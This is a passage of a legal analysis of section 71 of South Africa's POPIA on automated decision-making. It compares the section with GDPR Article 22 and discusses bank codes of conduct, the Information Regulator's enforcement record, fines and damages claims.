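| Sensitive data | No specific rule | Explicit consent or substantial public interest, with suitable measures |

Section 71 has no exception for explicit consent, although Novazi lists one. POPIA is stricter than the GDPR in this respect. Ticking a box to agree to automated decisions would not by itself allow a South African public body to make them.

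Section 71 is weaker than Article 22 of the GDPR when a contract is involved. Under Article 22(3), a refused loan applicant could insist that a person intervene, and an approved applicant would have the same safeguards. Section 71 does not expressly give either of them a human reviewer. The two laws are closer on decisions authorised by legislation, because Article 22(3) does not apply to those decisions and the safeguards are left to the authorising legislation.

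Article 22(4) restricts automated decisions that use special categories of data, such as information about health or religion. Alkalay criticises section 71 for having no equivalent and for not mentioning children. POPIA's general restrictions on processing special personal information and children's information still apply, so an insurer needs a lawful ground to use an applicant's medical history. Once it has one, section 71 applies to an automated decision based on that history in the same way as to any other.

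On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with rules on when controllers may make them. It would also have let controllers automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was abandoning a general ban.

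Member states were less keen on the change. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped the restructuring of Article 22. The Council agreed its position on the package on 21 October 2026, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that negotiations with the other EU institutions would follow. The existing Article 22 remains in force for now.

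### Whether anyone must tell the data subject

An applicant who is refused a loan may not know that software made the decision. Davis and Trott argue that POPIA imposes no duty to tell her, which makes the protection ineffective because people cannot enforce a right they do not know is at stake. They contrast this with Benin, whose law requires responsible parties to tell people when a decision was automated and to explain its logic and expected consequences.

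Novazi argues instead that section 71(3), together with sections 16, 17 and 18, requires responsible parties to tell data subjects that automated decision-making exists, how it works and what its consequences may be. Section 18 is the most relevant of the other three because it lists what a responsible party must tell people when it collects their information. Leipsig replies that this duty applies to collection and not to later decisions.

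Leipsig's argument about notice after a decision is more convincing. However, section 18 also imposes a general duty to give any further information needed to make the processing reasonable in the circumstances. A lender that knows its software will decide an application may well have to say so on the application form. Alkalay points out that section 18(4)(a) weakens this duty by letting data subjects consent to a responsible party's failure to comply, which they may do unknowingly by accepting standard terms.

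Section 71(3) itself may give a refused applicant a stronger argument. Leipsig says it requires only an opportunity to make representations, not notice that the opportunity exists. But a lender that keeps its procedure secret has arguably not provided an opportunity. This argument would help the applicant who scored 580, but not people whose decisions fall under the other exceptions.

People who suspect that software has made a decision about them can ask whether it did. Section 14(3) requires responsible parties to keep personal information used in a decision long enough for the data subject to request it, and Alkalay suggests that this could include the profile. To test how well such requests work, Davis and Hunter used POPIA and PAIA to ask 14 leading companies in financial services, retail and e-commerce how they used AI to profile customers. At least one member of the research team was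 a customer of each company. The researchers also approached the Department of Home Affairs and the National Department of Health.

Nearly a third of the companies did not reply, and only half gave any substantive answer about their use of AI for profiling. Financial companies generally confirmed that they used automated processing, but too vaguely to show what they had done with the researchers' information. One major bank sent the request to its fraud department, and another briefly sent it to human resources. The Department of Health had not published a PAIA manual, the public guide to making information requests, and Home Affairs had not updated its manual to include data protection procedures.

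The sample was small and the researchers chose it themselves, so the proportions are weak evidence about South African companies as a whole. The study also dates from September 2022, little more than a year after enforcement of POPIA began. But the companies were large and the people asking knew which laws to cite, so an ordinary customer would probably have found it no easier to get an answer.

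## How the Information Regulator has interpreted and enforced the rule

The Regulator does not appear to have published its own interpretation of section 71. Doing so could settle much of the uncertainty about the section in practice, for example about how much human review takes a decision outside it. Scholars writing in 2024 found no guidance note on section 71 or on AI, and none seems to have followed. The Regulator's website does have an entry on section 71, dated February 2023, in *Chapter 8 Rights of Data Subjects Regarding Direct Marketing*, a list of entries on that chapter of the Act.

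The Regulator has given more attention to direct marketing, which the same chapter covers, and published a guidance note on it on 4 December 2024. A guidance note does not bind the courts, but it shows organisations what the Regulator, which investigates them, expects. For section 71, the nearest substitute for such a note is the codes of conduct the Regulator has approved.

### The banking and credit bureau codes

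Codes of conduct mainly clarify how the Act's general conditions apply in a particular sector, but section 60(4)(a)(ii) also requires them to specify appropriate measures for automated decisions. The Regulator issued guidelines for developing codes on 15 February 2021. Its *Codes of Conducts* page also lists a checklist and a standard for handling complaints under codes, both from March 2021.

An industry body drafts a code and the Regulator decides whether to issue it. The Banking Association South Africa (BASA) submitted its draft on 31 May 2022, according to the Information Regulator's *Notice in terms of section 62(1) of the Act Code of Conduct* (2022). The Regulator announced on 24 June that it had received the draft, and gazetted the final code on 7 October, along with one from the Credit Bureau Association. Davis and Trott were therefore wrong to write in 2024 that no codes had been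 published.

POPIA defines "this Act" to include codes made under it, and under section 68 a breach of a code counts as a breach of the conditions for lawful processing. In a statement about the two codes, the Information Regulator (2022) warned members of both associations that it would use its enforcement powers against breaches.

Section 13 of the banking code, on automated decision-making, requires banks to identify the processes that involve such decisions, check that they are lawful, add safeguards and inform the people affected. The first two steps are useful because a bank cannot apply section 71 to a process it has not noticed. The duty to inform people may go further than the Act, which does not expressly require banks to tell someone that software made a decision.

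The banking code's weak point is its safeguards. The exception for codes covers a decision only if the code "specifies" appropriate measures, and an instruction to add safeguards leaves each bank to choose them. A clause giving every refused applicant a review by a credit officer within ten working days, for example, would specify a measure. On a strict reading, the banking code mostly commits banks to adding measures without specifying them, so a bank would be unwise to rely on it alone.

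This makes little difference for most lending, because the bank can use the contract exception if it lets the applicant make representations and explains the logic behind the decision. It matters more when the bank has no contract with the person, such as when its software flags a payee as a likely fraudster and blocks the payment. If section 71 covers that decision, the code of conduct may be the only exception the bank can rely on.

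The credit bureau code's contribution is less clear. Its contents page has no heading on automated decisions, although the Regulator's 2022 statement said the codes outline how to protect data subjects' interests in such decisions. Any protection must therefore come under another heading, where consumers are unlikely to look for it. If the code has no specific measures, it does not meet section 60(4) and gives credit bureaus no exception. That would be a serious problem for them if South African courts followed SCHUFA and treated a credit score as a decision.

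The credit bureau code has a five-year term, so it should come up for renewal in late 2027, when the Regulator could insist on a separate clause about scoring. The Regulator approved the existing text, which is some evidence of what it considers acceptable. However, an industry body wrote the draft, and a court could read section 71 more strictly.

No other sector has an approved code. The Information Regulator lists codes proposed in 2023 for research and for residential communities, but neither would help an employer, an insurer or a government department.

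### What banks report about automated decisions

Each year, the Banking Association South Africa (BASA) collects signed attestations of compliance from its member banks and reports to the Regulator. BASA's *Attestation of Compliance with the Code of Conduct* (2026) includes the forms that Absa, Access Bank and African Bank signed in October 2025. All three cover automated decision-making in the same single sentence, which states that the bank conducts it in accordance with section 13 of the code. The forms do not identify any system or safeguard. They also describe the bank's measures in general as "fully or partially implemented", so a bank could sign truthfully before it had fully implemented them.

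The Banking Association South Africa's *Annual Regulatory Report* (2026) covers 2025–2026. Twenty-six banks submitted attestations and one, Bank of Taiwan, did not. The National Financial Ombud, which handles complaints under the code, closed 12 privacy complaints in an average of 78 days and had eight more open. Three of the 12 ended in the customer's favour, including one in which the bank apologised and paid R5,000 after confirming system failures.

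None of the complaint themes BASA lists concerns automated decisions. Customers complained about disclosures to third parties, wrong contact details, debt collection, marketing and banks' refusal to delete information. BASA concludes that there were no systemic problems. But 12 complaints are very few for an industry that serves most of the country's adults, and customers notice an unwanted marketing message more easily than an automated refusal, so the complaints provide little evidence about automated lending.

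BASA's reports are unlikely to reveal more. Under paragraph 25 of its guidelines, the Regulator asks BASA how it monitored compliance, whether it found serious or systemic problems and how it resolved complaints. The headings BASA completes do not require it to state how many decisions its members automated, how many people made representations or how often a bank changed its decision. Those figures would show much better than an attestation whether the safeguards work.

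### The Regulator's views on AI

Pansy Tlakula chaired the Regulator from its launch in December 2016 until 30 November 2026. At a webinar in May 2026, she said that POPIA should remain the legal backbone of AI regulation, with AI-specific rules complementing it, according to *POPIA and AI*, a summary by Juta, the legal publisher that hosted the event. Juta lists explainability and fair automated decision-making among the principles that AI governance should follow.

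In September 2026, Tlakula spoke more about practical difficulties. According to *InfoReg unpacks regulatory complexities posed by AI* (Mzekandaba, 2026), she mentioned consent, retention and transparency, and doubted that organisations were building privacy into their systems from the start. Tshepo Boikanyo, the Regulator's executive for POPIA, said that AI models often keep personal information longer than its purpose allows. Mukelani Dimba, the executive for education and communication, complained that developers invite the Regulator to test projects only when about to expand them, which he considered too late.

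These concerns fall mainly under the Act's general conditions. Although the Regulator named automated decision-making systems among the technologies that create risks, none of the three officials explained when such a system would breach section 71. For example, an employer could not tell from their statements whether a manager's quick look at a ranking was enough human involvement.

Tlakula also said that South Africa did not even have a national AI policy, "so it's a free for all". The government had withdrawn its draft policy earlier in 2026, and no replacement had appeared by mid-November. Section 71 still applies, since a policy cannot amend an Act. But without a policy, it is unclear whether the Regulator will supervise AI more generally or share the work with a new body.

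Sizwe Snail ka Mtuze, a professor of cyber law and one of the Regulator's first members, has proposed an independent AI institute that would work with the Regulator on data infringements (Mzekandaba, 2026, *InfoReg must not be AI regulator, says ex-member*). He thinks the president should create it by proclamation now, so that it is already running when a policy arrives and legislation can follow.

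He and Tlakula disagree less than this suggests, because she was discussing which law should be the foundation and he was discussing which institution should be in charge. An AI institute could handle problems that section 71 does not cover, such as automated decisions made without a profile, while the Regulator continued to enforce POPIA.

Enforcement of POPIA began more than seven years after Parliament passed it, which supports Snail ka Mtuze's wish to start early. But a proclamation alone would achieve little if the institute had no legal power to demand documents or impose penalties. Under POPIA, complaints about section 71 go to the Regulator, so transferring them would also require an amendment. If two bodies shared the work, someone refused a loan would need to know which one could order the lender to act.

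The Regulator is changing its leadership while this remains undecided. A parliamentary committee has recommended Lebogang Stroom to succeed Tlakula, but as of 7 December 2026 the president still had to make the appointment (Mzekandaba, 2026, *New InfoReg leadership as Tlakula's term ends*). Boikanyo becomes chief executive on 4 January 2027.

### From a complaint to an enforcement notice

No enforcement notice, fine or judgment based on section 71 appears to have become public. The Information Regulator's *Enforcement Notices* page covers 2023 onwards, and the cases that have attracted attention concern matters such as data security and direct marketing. How a section 71 case would proceed has to be inferred from the Act and those other cases.

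If the lender that refused the applicant with a score of 580 is a bank and ignores her request for an explanation, she can complain to the bank and then to the National Financial Ombud. She can also complain to the Regulator under section 74, but section 77 allows the Regulator to take no action if she could reasonably have used a code's complaints procedure and did not.

Any person, not just the data subject, may complain under section 74. A consumer organisation could therefore complain about lending software on behalf of applicants who do not know that their refusals were automated. The Regulator can also investigate on its own initiative, or use section 89 to assess whether an organisation complies with the Act.

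After receiving a complaint, the Regulator can try to settle it, investigate it or refer it to its Enforcement Committee, which makes findings and recommendations that the Regulator does not have to accept. One case concerned CJC, an institution that had sent an email containing complainants' personal information. The committee found that CJC had not breached the rule on further processing. In a May 2026 enforcement notice, the Information Regulator (2026) disagreed and found a breach, because the complainants had not consented and no other legal basis applied.

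If the Regulator finds a breach, it can issue an enforcement notice under section 95. Michalsons' *POPIA enforcement notices* (2023), a law firm's guide, explains that a notice can require an organisation to take specified steps by a deadline or to stop processing information in a particular way. The Regulator could order the bank to explain the woman's score and consider her reply. It could also order the bank to stop refusing loans automatically until it had a procedure for applicants to make representations, which would also protect later applicants. The bank would have 30 days to appeal to the High Court under section 97.

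### Why a breach does not lead straight to a fine

The bank commits an offence under section 103 if it fails to comply with the enforcement notice, although breaching section 71 is not itself an offence. For failing to comply, a criminal court can impose a fine, up to ten years in prison, or both, under section 107. Alternatively, the Regulator can issue an infringement notice under section 109 with an administrative fine of up to R10 million. The bank can pay the fine, arrange to pay in instalments or choose to stand trial.

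The Regulator needed fewer steps to fine First National Bank (FNB) R1 million in October 2026. Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *FNB issued with R1m fine for POPIA violation* that a fault in FNB's mobile app had exposed the personal information of 88 home loan applicants to 696 unauthorised people. For nine of the applicants, the information included account numbers. Section 105 makes certain unlawful processing of account numbers an offence in its own right, so the Regulator could issue the enforcement notice and the fine together.

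Tredger (2026) reports in *SA's data legislation advancing but gaps remain* that Snail ka Mtuze cited the case as a sign that the Regulator was becoming more proactive. That may be true of data security, but the case shows little about how the Regulator enforces section 71. Although the people affected were loan applicants, the Regulator's findings concerned how FNB secured their information and how long it kept it, not how it decided on their loans. If FNB's software had unlawfully refused all 88 applicants, the Regulator would first have had to order the bank to correct its procedure.

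Tlakula called this opportunity to comply "the weakness in POPIA". She explains in *POPIA grace period limits regulator's fines* (Mzekandaba, 2026) that public bodies usually comply before the deadline, and the Regulator then cannot proceed with a fine. She was talking about public bodies, but a private company would have the same opportunity under section 71. It could refuse applicants unlawfully for years, correct its procedure after receiving a notice and pay no fine for the earlier decisions.

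The grace period is defensible because nobody has authoritatively explained what section 71 requires, and it would be harsh to fine a company for misjudging how much human review was enough. That argument would be much weaker if the Regulator published guidance, because companies could then check their systems against it before anyone complained.

Some of the fines the Regulator has imposed did not survive in full, or have yet to be paid:

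| Organisation | Fine | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice and Constitutional Development | R5 million | Challenged in court |
| Department of Basic Education | R5 million | Set aside by the High Court; under appeal |
| Blouberg Local Municipality | R500,000 | Reduced to R250,000 |
| FT Rams Consulting | R100,000 | Still being processed in September 2026 |
| Electoral Commission | R100,000 | Paid |
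| Lancet Laboratories | R100,000 | Paid |

The Basic Education case concerned the publication of school-leaving results in newspapers. Snail ka Mtuze believes the High Court may have been wrong, because he regards an examination number as personal information. The outcome of the appeal could also matter for section 71, because many automated systems identify people by a number.

The Blouberg case may be more relevant to the size of a fine. Juta's *Data Privacy Roundup for 2026 Q2* (2026) reports that the High Court in Polokwane halved the fine because the violation affected only one person and the municipality had taken corrective steps and had no earlier violations. A lender could use the same arguments if a single applicant complained. The Regulator would then need to show how many other people the software had refused in the same way, which it could find out by demanding the lender's records.

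### Suing for damages

An administrative fine does not compensate the applicant. To get compensation, she must bring a civil claim under section 99 or ask the Regulator to bring one for her. She does not have to prove that the bank acted intentionally or negligently, and the court can compensate her for distress as well as financial loss.

She would find it difficult to prove financial loss. If the bank would still have lawfully refused the loan after hearing her representations, the missing procedure caused her little financial loss. Her claim would be stronger if her score included someone else's unpaid account and she had to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, because she could then calculate her loss as the difference in interest.

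Section 99 also lets the bank argue that she consented to the breach. Her consent would not make the refusal lawful, but it could defeat her claim for damages if it was voluntary, specific and informed, as the Act's definition requires. A bank that hid a consent clause in its standard terms would struggle to meet that test.
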